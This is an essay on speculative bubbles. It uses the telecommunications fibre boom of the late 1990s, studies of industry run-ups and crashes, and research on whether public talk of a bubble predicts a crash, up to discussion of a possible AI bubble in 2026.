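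Counting miles of fibre would not have revealed the problem. Galbi, in *Growth in the "New Economy"*, found that US fibre mileage grew about 25% a year at the start of the 1990s and only about 18% a year at the end, because the established local companies, which owned two-thirds of it, were adding fibre more slowly. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the routes that each long-distance company built from those it swapped or leased from rivals, and concluded that the physical building was not excessive. There could still have been a glut of capacity, because he measured miles of route, and a single route can hold many strands, each of which could by then carry far more traffic.

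### What an outsider could have checked

In *Technology manias*, Odlyzko lists the "transparent nonsense" in talks by O'Dell and Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, as one of four warning signals. Anyone in the audience could have caught some of it. O'Dell said at Stanford that UUNET's network was growing tenfold a year, but his own slides showed sevenfold growth. The slides also gave the network's size in mid-1997 as 5,281 miles of a standard high-speed line. At tenfold a year, it would have had only about five miles three years earlier.

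Sidgmore told a magazine in 1998 that internet revenue was doubling each year while bandwidth grew tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out that both claims could ordinarily be true only if UUNET's prices had fallen to a fifth of their level, which they had not. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives another check that requires no inside information. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have multiplied by almost 17 million. Every internet user in the world would then have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, but most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

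Odlyzko's next signal is that WorldCom said growth was tenfold a year, while Global Crossing, another network builder, said it was twofold. Investors could have compared the two statements. If two networks started at the same size and grew at those rates, one would be 125 times as large as the other after three years.

The remaining signals were harder to use. WorldCom told some people that its heavy capital spending was over and others that it would keep growing tenfold a year, but an outsider would have had to hear both versions to notice the contradiction. Odlyzko also says that the premises financial analysts relied on were "violated right and left", but he gives no example, so this signal cannot be tested. He published the list in 2008, when he knew how the boom had ended.

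Even the good signals did not show when the boom would end. The evidence against the traffic forecast was public in October 1998, when the journal First Monday published Coffman and Odlyzko's paper. The Nasdaq roughly tripled over the next 17 months, although by October 2002 it was at least a fifth below its October 1998 level.

### Why the correct figures changed so little

The claim was often useful to the people who repeated it. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited it to analysts in 2000 as proof that American fibre could not meet demand. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, recommended Level 3 in 1998, arguing that any available bandwidth would get used, just as attics get filled. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999.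 Two years later he told Dreazen that the markets had believed the story "lock, stock and barrel".

Others besides Coffman and Odlyzko disputed the 90-day figure. The consulting firms Probe Research and Ovum estimated that growth was closer to a doubling each year, and a joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, which drew partly on Coffman and Odlyzko, reached a similar estimate. Another consulting firm, RHK, put growth higher, at about 200% a year. In its slides, CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, accepted the 90-day figure only "maybe for a few months in 1995-1996".

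Many engineers also knew that UUNET's claim about traffic growth was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked the mailing list what its members had believed during the boom and summarized the replies. Those who had joined the industry late or worked at small firms tended to believe UUNET, since their own traffic had often grown very quickly. One remembered thousandfold growth in two years. Veterans at large firms had rejected the claim by the late 1990s, because they could see how much traffic they exchanged with UUNET and which customers it was winning. They didn't say so publicly, in some cases because they felt it would be disloyal to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at one backbone company, Genuity, feared that admitting to slower growth would make people think they were losing market share. These are memories from a decade later, and some of the veterans may have been less certain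 at the time.

The correct figure was not widely known even within AT&T. Staff in its internet division had not heard of the company's own research and were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. At a meeting at the end of 2000, Odlyzko convinced the managers that internet traffic was only doubling each year. Many seemed disappointed, which surprised him because AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was gaining on its rivals. But the managers' belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

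The correct growth figure was also good news for companies building networks. Internet traffic was growing far faster than telephone calls or traffic on private lines, and in 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko wrote that high-speed lines were scarce and took close to a year to obtain. They did not predict a glut, so an investor who accepted their paper in full might still have bought shares in a network builder. By early 2001, after the peak, Odlyzko was writing of a "current bubble in optical networking stocks."

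It is unclear how much of the spending the 100-day claim caused. Kevin Werbach, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, told Dreazen that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002), Senator John McCain blamed the 1996 Act and executives' greed as well as hype about data traffic.

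### How bad it was

After shares had started to fall, Hardy reported in *Is too much fiber not enough?* that Wall Street expected years of excess capacity, while fibre manufacturers and their trade association forecast a shortage. Wall Street was right, since companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States in 2002, according to the research firm Telegeography. Bandwidth prices had fallen an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, a total drop of about 88%.

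InternetNews reported fears that the clean-up would rival the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many American lenders failed, and predicted that the shake-out would dwarf that of the dotcoms. The sector cut about 484,000 American jobs between the start of 2001 and the middle of 2002 and lost $2 trillion of stock-market value, according to the Senate committee chairman's opening statement. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002, when Sidgmore was chief executive. AP called it the biggest corporate filing in history. Noam reports that capital spending by network firms halved and that the industry did not stabilize until 2004, about four years after the share-price peak.

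*Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports that a record $96.9 billion of American and Canadian high-yield bonds defaulted in 2002. Telecommunications firms accounted for 52% of that, or about $50 billion. Holders of defaulted communications bonds recovered an average of 16.6% of face value, so they lost about $42 billion that year. In Europe, 40.5% of high-yield bonds by value defaulted, and well over 90% of those were in telecommunications.

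Credit ratings were a poor guide to the largest failure, that of WorldCom. Its bonds were rated investment grade, meaning relatively safe, until May 2002, and it defaulted within two months of losing that rating. Investors who had bought the bonds at $40 a few months earlier recovered $12 to $14. The overall default rate was a better signal because it began to rise in 1999, before share prices peaked. Altman and Bana trace the early defaults to careless lending between 1996 and 1998.

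The damage did not spread as far as the savings and loan comparison implied. Altman and Bana describe the fall in the high-yield market as orderly, with little panic, and the recession of 2001 was short. The crash was among equipment suppliers, and customers kept their service. Odlyzko notes in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising and that mobile phones were booming.

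### Filling the cables

At the end of 2002, American backbone traffic totalled about 100,000 terabytes a month, or roughly 300 billion bits a second. A single strand of fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 billion bits a second. Coffman and Odlyzko still thought that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling.

The figures for 1997 to 2001 imply a longer wait. Potential capacity had grown about 125 times more than demand. If the two were in balance at the end of 1997, demand would have needed seven years to catch up if it doubled every year, until about 2008, or 14 years at the 40% growth that Cerf expected. But this assumes that owners would fit every strand with the newest equipment, which is expensive, and they had no reason to do so until customers appeared. The capacity in service was much smaller and could have filled sooner.

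In 2008 Odlyzko still described about $100 billion of spending on long-distance fibre as wasted, apart from some indirect benefits. Seventeen years later, O'Trakoun (2025) wrote in *Seeing Double*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that demand eventually caught up and the investment did not go to waste, though he doesn't say when demand caught up.

Later growth in demand did little for the investors who had paid for the cables. Companies that had shed their debts in bankruptcy could undercut those that hadn't, and survivors could buy networks cheaply. Level 3's shares had lost more than 95% of their value by 2002. A group led by Warren Buffett, who had refused to buy technology shares during the boom, then invested $500 million in the company, which began buying weaker rivals.

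## Which warning signs predict crashes across many booms

Checking a traffic forecast or a railway's revenue per mile takes knowledge of one industry, but economists have also looked for warning signs that work across many booms, using little more than share prices and company accounts. Some of this work responds to Fama, who defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Meeting that definition requires a sign that was visible before the fall and that usually comes before other falls too, not just evidence that prices once rose and then fell.

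Greenwood and colleagues tried to identify the warning signs of a crash by listing every American industry whose shares boomed between 1928 and 2012, including the many booms that are not remembered as bubbles.

### What happens after an industry doubles

"Bubbles for Fama" divides American companies into 48 industries and leaves out any industry with fewer than ten firms. To qualify, an industry's shares had to double in two years, both outright and relative to the market, and return at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries only recovering from a slump. Of the 40 that qualified, 21 then crashed, losing at least 40% within two years.

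On average, the shares returned 7% in the year after joining the list and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise alone does not predict unusually low returns. But the average combines 21 industries that crashed, losing an average of 42% over two years, with 19 that gained an average of 46%.

The chance of a crash grew with the size of the run-up. The table also includes results for 107 run-ups in 31 other countries between 1987 and 2012, and for higher and lower thresholds. A "further boom" is a gain of at least 40% over the next two years, after subtracting the interest on cash.

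| Rise in two years, outright and relative to the market | US run-ups | Crashed | Further boom | Run-ups abroad | Crashed | Further boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% | 29% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% | 26% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% | 26% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% | 23% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% | 16% |

A forecaster who waited for a price rise of 150% before predicting a crash would have been right in 12 of 15 cases. This warning is more reliable than a doubling in price, but it comes after the price has risen another 25%, and 15 cases is a small sample.

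An American industry picked in a random month had a 14% chance of crashing within two years. From this base rate, which is odds of 14 to 86, a doubling raised the odds to 21 to 19, about seven times as high. Very few market signals are that strong. But because crashes are uncommon, the chance of one after a doubling was still only slightly more than half, so nearly half the alarms were false. The signal was weaker abroad, where the base rate was 24% and 53 of the 107 run-ups crashed, so a doubling roughly tripled the odds.

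Most crashes also came without such a warning. For example, many industries that had never boomed fell by 40% in the Depression. The American data cover 49,541 industry-months (one industry in one month), and a crash followed about 7,000 of them (14%) within two years. The 21 correct alarms could cover at most about 500 of those 7,000.

### What an early seller gives up

An investor who sold as soon as her industry joined the list and bought short-term government debt would have been, on average, 10 percentage points ahead after two years of someone who kept the shares. She would have been 53 points ahead in the 21 crashes and 37 points behind in the other 19 cases. The debt paid about 10% over two years on average. After only one year, she would have been 3 points behind on average.

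Selling looked worse after one year because prices usually kept rising at first. In the run-ups that crashed, prices peaked an average of six months after the alarm, having risen another 30%. A share that followed these averages would have risen from 100 on the day of the alarm to 130 at the peak, then fallen 60% to 52. Individual cases varied widely. Four industries peaked in the month of the alarm, including coal in June 2008. In seven of the 21 run-ups that crashed, shares were still higher a year after the alarm, and computer hardware had doubled again. In Germany the alarm came in March 1998, 23 months before the peak, and prices rose another 107%.

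In other countries, selling after a run-up could have been a reasonable decision and still led to disappointing results. In a 2017 draft of the study, Greenwood and colleagues calculated that someone who sold after every foreign run-up and held cash was about level with other investors after two years and about 30 points behind after four.

Investors who sold did better by moving to cash than by buying shares in other industries, because the wider market tended to fall too. In the two years after the alarms that preceded crashes, the American market lost an average of 13%.

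### Signs that might separate the crashes from the rest

The warning would be much more useful if another sign could distinguish the 21 crashes from the 19 false alarms. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven candidates, nearly all suggested by earlier writers on bubbles. The table compares eight of them when each industry joined the list. A rank of 60 means that the typical company in the industry scored higher than 60% of all listed companies.

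| Sign | US run-ups that crashed | US run-ups that didn't | Run-ups abroad that crashed | Run-ups abroad that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (points of the two-year rise that came in the second year) | 123 | 91 | 194 | 113 |
| Volatility rank | 51 | 49 | 58 | 42 |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 | −3 | +9 | +3 |
| Share of firms that had issued new shares | 34% | 22% | 58% | 43% |
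| Lead of newer firms' share returns over older firms' (points) | +5 | −2 | +91 | +6 |
| Age rank of firms | 72 | 57 | 54 | 63 |
| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 | 59 | 57 |
| Price of the national market relative to ten-year earnings | 25 | 19 | 31 | 20 |

Acceleration, meaning how much of a price rise came recently, was the best of the warning signs at predicting crashes. Suppose share prices in two industries both rise from 100 to 250 in two years. Industry A reaches 200 after the first year and gains 50 points in the second, while industry B reaches only 120 and then gains 130. This evidence suggests that industry B is more likely to crash.

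Nearly all the run-ups involved volatile shares, whose prices move a lot from day to day. The level of volatility therefore did not distinguish the crashes in the United States, but a rise in volatility over the previous year did. In other countries, the level was the stronger signal.

Share issuance predicted crashes in the United States, but less clearly elsewhere. A firm counted as an issuer if it had listed for the first time or increased its share count by at least 5% within a year.

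Whether the newness of an industry's firms predicts a crash depends on how one measures newness. Crashes were more common when the shares of an industry's newer firms had risen faster than those of its older ones. But the American industries that crashed tended to have older firms than those that didn't, the opposite of what happened abroad and of what most accounts of bubbles would suggest. This may be because the American list includes old industries such as chemicals and steel.

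Turnover, the proportion of shares that change hands, did not help predict crashes because it was equally far above normal in run-ups that crashed and those that did not. In the American cases, companies' sales growth did not distinguish the two groups either.

Testing eleven signs raises the chance that some will appear to work by luck. If none had any value and each had a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passed would be 43%. In the American data, only acceleration passes after a strict correction for this. Six signs pass after a looser correction, which accepts that about a tenth of those that pass may do so by luck. Abroad, four signs pass after the strict correction and eight after the looser one.

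The 2017 draft gives hit rates for alarms that require a second warning sign besides a run-up. Requiring high volatility cut the 40 alarms to 20, of which 12 crashed. Requiring high share issuance cut them to 13, of which nine crashed, a hit rate of 69%, but missed the other 12 crashes. Picking 13 of the 40 run-ups at random would catch at least nine crashes about one time in eight. The thresholds also came from the same 40 cases, so a forecaster who used them on new booms should expect a somewhat lower hit rate.

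Investors would have gained modestly from acting on these signs, and only if they were patient. Holding every industry on the list returned 7% after one year, 0% after two and 5% after four. Selling the industries with high volatility and moving to cash returned 7%, 8% and 17% over the same periods.

### How few episodes there are

The 21 American crashes belong to about eight episodes. Four of the industries that crashed had boomed in 1928 and 1929 and five in 1999 and 2000, and the rest cluster around 1937, 1961, 1968, 1972, 1980 and 2007. Six of the 19 false alarms date from the two years after November 1965. Restaurant and hotel shares joined the list in November 1967, and real estate shares joined six months later on the same sign. Restaurant and hotel shares never fell more than 29% in the following two years, but real estate shares fell 52%.

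Greenwood and colleagues allow for this by treating run-ups that began in the same calendar year as related. But they still treat run-ups that began in 1928 as unrelated to those that began in 1929, and likewise for 1999 and 2000.

The whole market's valuation averaged 25 times ten-year earnings in the run-ups that crashed, compared with 19 in the others. If the five crashes from 1999 and 2000 had valuations of about 42, close to the record high, the other 16 averaged about 20, and the internet boom would account for nearly all the difference. The foreign data can't show whether the difference holds outside that boom, because 88% of them come from 1996 or later and include it.

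### The record back to 1792

Goetzmann and colleagues extended the record for the whole market with a price index of 100 large American companies that begins in 1792. For industries, they extended the list of run-ups to 2024 and built a second list from data for 1871 to 1938 compiled by the Cowles Commission, a research body founded by the same Alfred Cowles who tested forecasters.

The industry results closely match the earlier ones. Under almost the same definition, there were 48 run-ups in the modern data and 52 in the older data, and in both sets prices were flat on average afterwards. The older list is not entirely a fresh test, because it also includes the 1920s boom.

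Whether a boom in the whole market continued or reversed depended on its size and the period measured. After a 50% rise over three years, full reversals outnumbered further 50% rises by 23 to 14 within one year, but further rises outnumbered full reversals by 111 to 27 within three years. The market doubled over three years in only 65 overlapping windows. Within five years of those doublings, ten cases had reversed completely and seven had doubled again. Goetzmann and colleagues write that further booms are likelier than reversals at every threshold, but full reversals were slightly more common after a doubling.

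They found that an industry that had doubled within 12 months was much more likely than usual both to crash over the next year and to boom again. Greenwood and colleagues, by contrast, found that the chance of a further boom does not rise after a run-up.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Goetzmann and colleagues compare prices at the start and end of one year. Greenwood and colleagues count a crash if prices fall 40% from any point within two years, but count a further boom only if the gain remains at the end of the two years. Computer hardware shares rose 103% in the year after March 1999, but a year later they were a third below their March 1999 value. A one-year test would record a large gain, while the two-year test records a crash and no boom.

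The definitions also explain why Goetzmann and colleagues call bubbles extremely rare while Greenwood and colleagues find crashes in more than half their cases. The industries that crashed had risen an average of 172% in two years. A share that started at 100 and followed the averages would have reached 272 when the warning sign appeared, peaked at about 354, and then fallen 60% to about 142. Greenwood and colleagues count that as a crash, but Goetzmann and colleagues would not count it as a bubble because they use the term only for market booms that lose their entire gain.

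Researchers still disagree about whether a run-up helps predict crashes beyond what volatility does. Goetzmann and colleagues think a boom mostly identifies industries whose prices will keep swinging widely, which makes both large gains and large losses more common. Greenwood and colleagues accept that volatile industries crash more often, but they find that a run-up adds information. In their 2017 draft, controlling for an industry's earlier volatility reduced the estimated effect of a doubling on the chance of a crash only from 0.71 to 0.62. However, they measured volatility before the run-up, so they did not account for industries that became volatile during the boom. On either view, a forecaster who sees an industry's prices double can predict large moves with some confidence, but needs more evidence to predict that they will be downward.

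A crash that has already started is a warning of further falls, but only for a short time. The American market fell at least 30% in a year in 47 windows. In 13 of them it fell another 30% within the next year, and in seven it recovered fully. Within five years, full recoveries outnumbered further falls by 21 to 6. These figures come from a market that survived, and the same count for Russia before 1917 would look very different.

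### Which technologies produce bubbles

Other studies start from inventions instead of share prices. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) tests for bubbles in the shares of the companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000. It finds bubbles for 37 of the innovations (73%).

The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, attracted more public attention at launch, or made other products more valuable. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), gives the smartphone and its apps as an example of the last kind. Companies usually sold new shares during the bubble and raised more money when the bubble was larger. This agrees with Greenwood and colleagues' finding on share issuance.

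The companies' shares also beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble, so an investor who bought early and held through the fall still did well, though one who bought near the peak would not have. The 73% figure suggests that major innovations usually come with bubbles. It isn't the chance that a current boom will crash, because the sample contains only innovations that turned out to be major, and the study's definition of a bubble includes the fall.

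Goldfarb and Kirsch used the 58 innovations in their study to develop a four-factor framework for why some technologies set off speculation and others don't. The first factor is uncertainty about how a technology will make money, and for whom. The second is the existence of "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. Maryland Smith's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* quotes their example of electric vehicles, which both Tesla and General Motors make, though Tesla's shares are more exciting to buy. The other two factors are novice investors and a persuasive story that widely reported events lead many people to believe at the same time.

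eToys had all four. Nobody knew whether online shops would replace ordinary ones, the company did nothing else, and the public could buy its shares. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, also had a story that turned its losses into an advantage. The company was "losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand", Goldfarb and Kirsch quote him as saying.

The framework can identify a boom that is at risk, but it is a poor guide to timing because all four factors may be present for years. The factors are also harder to measure than a share price. In 1997, two observers could have agreed that the internet had a persuasive story but disagreed about whether it was too persuasive. Some of Greenwood and colleagues' signs are rough numerical measures of the same factors. For example, when newer firms' share prices rise fastest and many companies are selling shares, investors probably have plenty of pure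 plays to choose from.

### Whether a rational market could look the same

All this work assumes that a crash means investors had made a mistake. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which the shares of companies using a new technology rise and then fall even though investors are rational and never expect to lose money.

Investors in the model don't know how much the technology will raise productivity, so they begin by watching a few small companies use it. At this stage a failure would hurt only those companies. Investors can protect themselves by holding other shares, and they are willing to pay high prices. Good results raise expected profits and share prices. But they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then nobody can escape its risks by owning something else. Investors therefore demand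 a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Shortly before adoption, this can outweigh the rise in expected profits, and prices fall even though the news is still good.

These bubbles are partly a product of hindsight, because historians study the technologies that spread and overlook the many that didn't. For the ones that spread, prices first rose on good news and then fell because of the added risk. Pástor and Veronesi describe the resulting bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". If they are right, the search for warning signs is largely hopeless.

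They found the pattern in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's beta, which measures how strongly shares move with the whole market, doubled, and its volatility tripled. They also found it in American railway shares, which fell further than other shares before and during 1857, about when the railways began to expand west of the Mississippi. But the financial panic of 1857 could explain a widespread fall that year. Campbell and Turner tested a similar explanation on the British railways of the 1840s, with little success.

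Greenwood and colleagues raised two objections to the theory in their 2017 draft. The return that investors demand should change gradually, but in 17 of the 21 crashes the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. The theory also gives no clear reason why crashes should be more common after larger run-ups.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a problem inside the model. Its size depends on the gap between two prices for the new companies' shares, one if the economy will never adopt the technology (P₁) and one if it adopts it immediately (P₂):

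log(P₁ / P₂) = γ × σ² × A², where A = τ − (1 − e^(−φτ)) / φ.

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, σ is their uncertainty about the technology's yearly gain in productivity, τ is the number of years left in the model, and φ is how quickly productivity returns to its average. In the original paper, γ is 4 and φ is 0.355. With 20 years left, A is 17.2. Immediate adoption then makes the shares worth 11% less if σ is one percentage point and 38% less if it is two.

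The shares lose this much whenever adoption comes, so a crash is visible only if the loss arrives suddenly. Pástor and Veronesi mainly analysed a version in which the economy decides on one fixed date whether to adopt. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the whole loss arrives at once. If the economy can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected date slightly closer. The loss is then spread over years and rising profits outweigh it, and Gutierrez and Ready found that share prices climb without a crash.

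Pástor and Veronesi had said that the two versions behave alike, but for the flexible version they reported only the ratio of share prices to the companies' book value. That ratio rises, then falls because investors expect unusually high productivity to return to its average. But book value grows faster than the ratio shrinks, so the share price keeps rising. Extreme assumptions can still produce a crash in the flexible version, though Gutierrez and Ready consider those assumptions implausible.

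The model also requires profits to keep improving while prices fall. Gutierrez and Ready found that profits fell along with prices in the internet crash among the most expensive fifth of Nasdaq companies, measured by price relative to sales. Among companies held by five AI-focused funds, they found that prices and profits rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. By then a large majority of firms in one survey were using AI, so under the model the AI companies' shares should probably have started to fall. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that this mechanism is unlikely to be the cause if an AI bubble bursts, though their evidence concerns only one rational explanation.

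Andrei and Carlin (2017), in *Asset Pricing in the Quest for the New El Dorado*, offer another model, in which companies compete to dominate a new market. Each invests too much because the winners will earn large profits. Share prices jump, then drop steeply once it becomes clear who has won. Investors in this model need not be irrational either. The model resembles the telecommunications boom, in which companies planned to win market shares that added up to many times the actual demand.

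Whether the crashes were predictable matters more to a forecaster than which of these theories is right. Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that they were, to a limited degree. But investors could still have known the risk and thought it worth taking, because the signal is right about half the time.

### Debt and severity

None of these signs shows how much damage a crash will do outside the stock market. The best predictor of that is debt. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied share and housing bubbles in 17 countries over 140 years and found that some did enormous economic damage while others did little, depending on credit. Bubbles that grew during a credit boom were more likely to lead to a financial crisis, and deeper recessions and slower recoveries tended to follow them. Housing bubbles financed by credit were especially dangerous.

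An example shows why. Suppose a company spends $100 on a network that turns out to be worth $50. If shareholders provided all the money, they lose $50 and nobody defaults. If they provided $20 and lenders $80, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $30, or 37.5% of what they lent. If a bank with $100 of assets and $10 of capital has lent $20 to companies like this one, it loses $7.50, three-quarters of its capital. It then has to raise new money or cut its lending sharply, including to businesses that had nothing to do with the network.

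Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* contrasts the 2007–2009 recession, which the housing bust set off, with the milder 2001 recession that followed the dotcom crash. The same organization's *Must-Read* (2015) quotes Jordà and colleagues as saying that the dotcom episode had encouraged the belief that central banks could manage the aftermath of any bubble. The 2008 crisis badly damaged that belief.

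Debt is a practical warning sign because borrowing is visible before prices fall, but it doesn't show when a crash will come. The finding is also only a tendency among countries whose worst crises often came at the same time, as in the 1930s and in 2008.

The technology booms in earlier sections fit the pattern fairly well. Shareholders bore most of the losses on the railways of the 1840s, and the financial system survived. The booms of the 1860s and 1920s relied more on borrowing. The first ended in a panic and the second in the Depression, though bank failures and other causes also contributed to the Depression.

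The telecommunications boom fits this pattern less well. Its companies had borrowed heavily and defaults reached a record, yet the recession of 2001 was short. Much of the loss fell on investors in risky bonds, who could absorb it without cutting off credit to everyone else. An observer in 1999 who considered how much the industry had borrowed, but not who had lent the money, would probably have predicted a worse recession.

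## Whether public talk of a bubble predicts a crash

Public worry about a bubble is easier to observe than debt or share issuance, and optimists and pessimists both cite it as evidence for their view. In June 2011 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had co-founded Netscape, told a conference that nobody in a bubble thinks it is one, so he hoped for lots of stories about a bubble. Fortune's *If it looks like a bubble and walks like a bubble* (2011) contrasted this with a remark by Jason Pontin, the editor of Technology Review, that widespread, worried speculation about a bubble means there is one. The Fortune writer thought history supported Pontin.

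The next two years supported Andreessen's view. By June 2013 the Nasdaq was about a quarter higher than on the day he spoke, and in the meantime it never fell as much as a fifth below that level. But this is one case, and much of the worry in 2011 concerned young internet companies that had not yet gone public.

The argument came back with AI. In November 2025 Cathie Wood, the head of the investment firm ARK, said she was reassured that so many people were worried about an AI hype cycle, because the technology and telecommunications bubble had been very different. Lamont, a portfolio manager who was a finance professor during the dotcom boom, replied that people in a bubble usually know it and argue about it constantly.

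### What newspapers printed before the crashes of 1929 and 2000

Wood was wrong about the 1990s, when people did talk publicly of a bubble. Lamont quotes a New York Times headline of 6 January 1999 reporting that economists rejected the notion of a stock market "bubble". Their rejection would not have been news unless other people believed in one. A month later at Davos, Bill Gates wondered aloud why people paid so much for internet shares. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal counted journalists' uses of the word "bubble" and found that they rose steadily in the late 1990s, to almost 6,000 in 1999.

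In 1929 journalists rarely used the word "bubble", but they reported the same argument. Between February and June the New York Times covered a broker defending speculation against the charge of gambling, a speaker who told businessmen that the mania endangered the nation, and a stormy Senate debate about a "speculative orgy". By then lenders were also charging unusually high rates on loans to share buyers. Lamont adds that people wrote poems, songs and essays about the South Sea and Mississippi bubbles around 1720.

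This evidence disproves the claim that a bubble can exist only if everyone is unaware of it. It doesn't show that public talk of a bubble predicts a crash, because Lamont took his examples from years that ended in a crash. A fair test would also count the worried headlines from years that didn't, and he says he has not done a rigorous analysis of that kind.

His examples are also a poor guide to timing. The headline of January 1999 appeared 14 months before the Nasdaq's peak, and the index more than doubled in between. Mentions of "bubble" peaked in 2002, the year share prices reached their low.

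Lamont did not treat talk of a bubble as sufficient evidence of one. Early in 2026, when leaders at Davos were answering questions about an AI bubble, he wrote that the market had not yet reached bubble territory. By November he put the chance of a bubble at 70%. The talk had continued all year, but one big reason for his new estimate, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, was that well-informed investors were getting out of shares.

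The kind of worry also matters. Lamont looks for investors who think the market is overvalued but keep buying because they expect it to rise further. Wood's argument seems to depend on worried people staying out of the market, but many hedge funds in 1999 held technology shares that they probably knew were overpriced.

### Shares that doubled and then halved

The best evidence for Wood's view comes from individual companies. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, who also led the study of industry run-ups, examined 5,306 episodes over 43 years in which an expensive American share doubled and then halved. As prices surged, analysts forecast exceptional earnings growth and high near-term returns. Short interest, the proportion of a company's shares that short sellers have borrowed and sold, stayed low. Press articles rarely used the word "bubble", even while the shares were collapsing. An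 early version of the paper was called *Bubble Beliefs* and a later one *Optimism Everywhere*, and Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025) reprints the abstract.

Stolborg and Greenwood chose the shares they studied after those shares had crashed. Their results describe what people say before a crash, but a forecaster needs to know how often public talk of a bubble is followed by a crash. Evidence Investor therefore goes too far in concluding that bubbles do not become obvious before they burst.

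The finding that most crashes come without bubble talk is not enough to establish whether such talk predicts a crash. Suppose 1,000 shares double and 400 of them later halve. Journalists call 40 of those 400 a bubble beforehand, so 90% of the crashes come without a warning in the press. The value of the warnings depends on how often journalists also use the word about the 600 shares that don't crash. If they use it about 60, a share called a bubble has a 40% chance of crashing, the same as any share on the list, and the articles are useless. If they use it about 180, the chance is 18%, and Wood is right that worry is reassuring. If they use it about only ten, the chance is 80%, and worry predicts a crash very well.

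One result avoids this problem. Stolborg and Greenwood report that the most bullish forecasts go with the highest risk of a crash. To find this, they must have included shares that didn't crash. The result suggests that agreement among optimists is a warning. *Mining the Web for the Voice of the Herd* (2012) is based on a similar idea, that bubbles occur when everybody talks about the market and holds the same positive view of it, and uses language statistics to look for this.

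The investment blogger mrzepczynski (2025), in *Bubbles and crash risk is associated with positive expectations*, asks whether optimism drives prices up or rising prices make analysts optimistic. A forecaster can use the signal either way, but if analysts are merely following prices, their optimism may add little information beyond the price rise itself. Low short interest is also weak evidence that nobody had doubts, because betting against a rising share can be difficult and ruinous, as it was in the dotcom boom.

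### Worry that faded before the peak

Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes Stolborg and Greenwood's account of press coverage of Yahoo, the web portal. Articles treating Yahoo as a bubble became more common about a year before its shares peaked. Once the shares were collapsing, the proportion of such articles was about half its 1997 and 1998 level. It rose again only in 2003, when everyone could see what had happened. The study contrasts Yahoo with GameStop, a chain of video game shops whose shares soared in early 2021, but Klement says most coverage resembled Yahoo's.

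Writers may tire of warning about something that doesn't happen, as Bagehot seems to have done in the 1860s. Odlyzko infers from Bagehot's failure that we should not expect regulators to detect future bubbles, according to the abstract in Just Money's *Current Scholarship*.

Interest in an AI bubble also came in waves. Evidence Investor reports that Google searches for "AI bubble" peaked in November 2025 and faded by January 2026. American share indexes reached a high in early October 2026 and then mostly fell, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026). If the boom ended that October, the searches peaked about 11 months too early, much as the articles on Yahoo did.

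Search figures are a weak measure, though. Google shows interest relative to the highest point in the period a user selects, so a later surge can make an earlier peak look small. Its figures also start in 2004, after the dotcom boom.

Public worry about a bubble does not always fade before the market peaks. The Times began campaigning against railway speculation shortly before shares peaked in 1845, and the newspaper headlines of 1929 appeared within seven months of the peak. The claim in Klement's title is therefore too strong as a general rule, at least for whole markets.

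### 170 years of The Economist

Sceptics and optimists usually argue from a few famous booms. In November 2026 Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge published a study that also covers ordinary years. It uses a much longer record than Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023) used in *Bubbles Talk*, where they tried to improve predictions of bubbles by summarizing market narratives.

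Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, describes a study that used the archive of The Economist from 1843 to 2013, about 796,000 articles. A large language model picked out about 468,000 articles that discussed financial markets in substance, then scored each on several features of speculative bubbles, including particular financial indicators and the intensity of speculative stories. The researchers fed the scores into three statistical models, which weighted them differently, and compared the results with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

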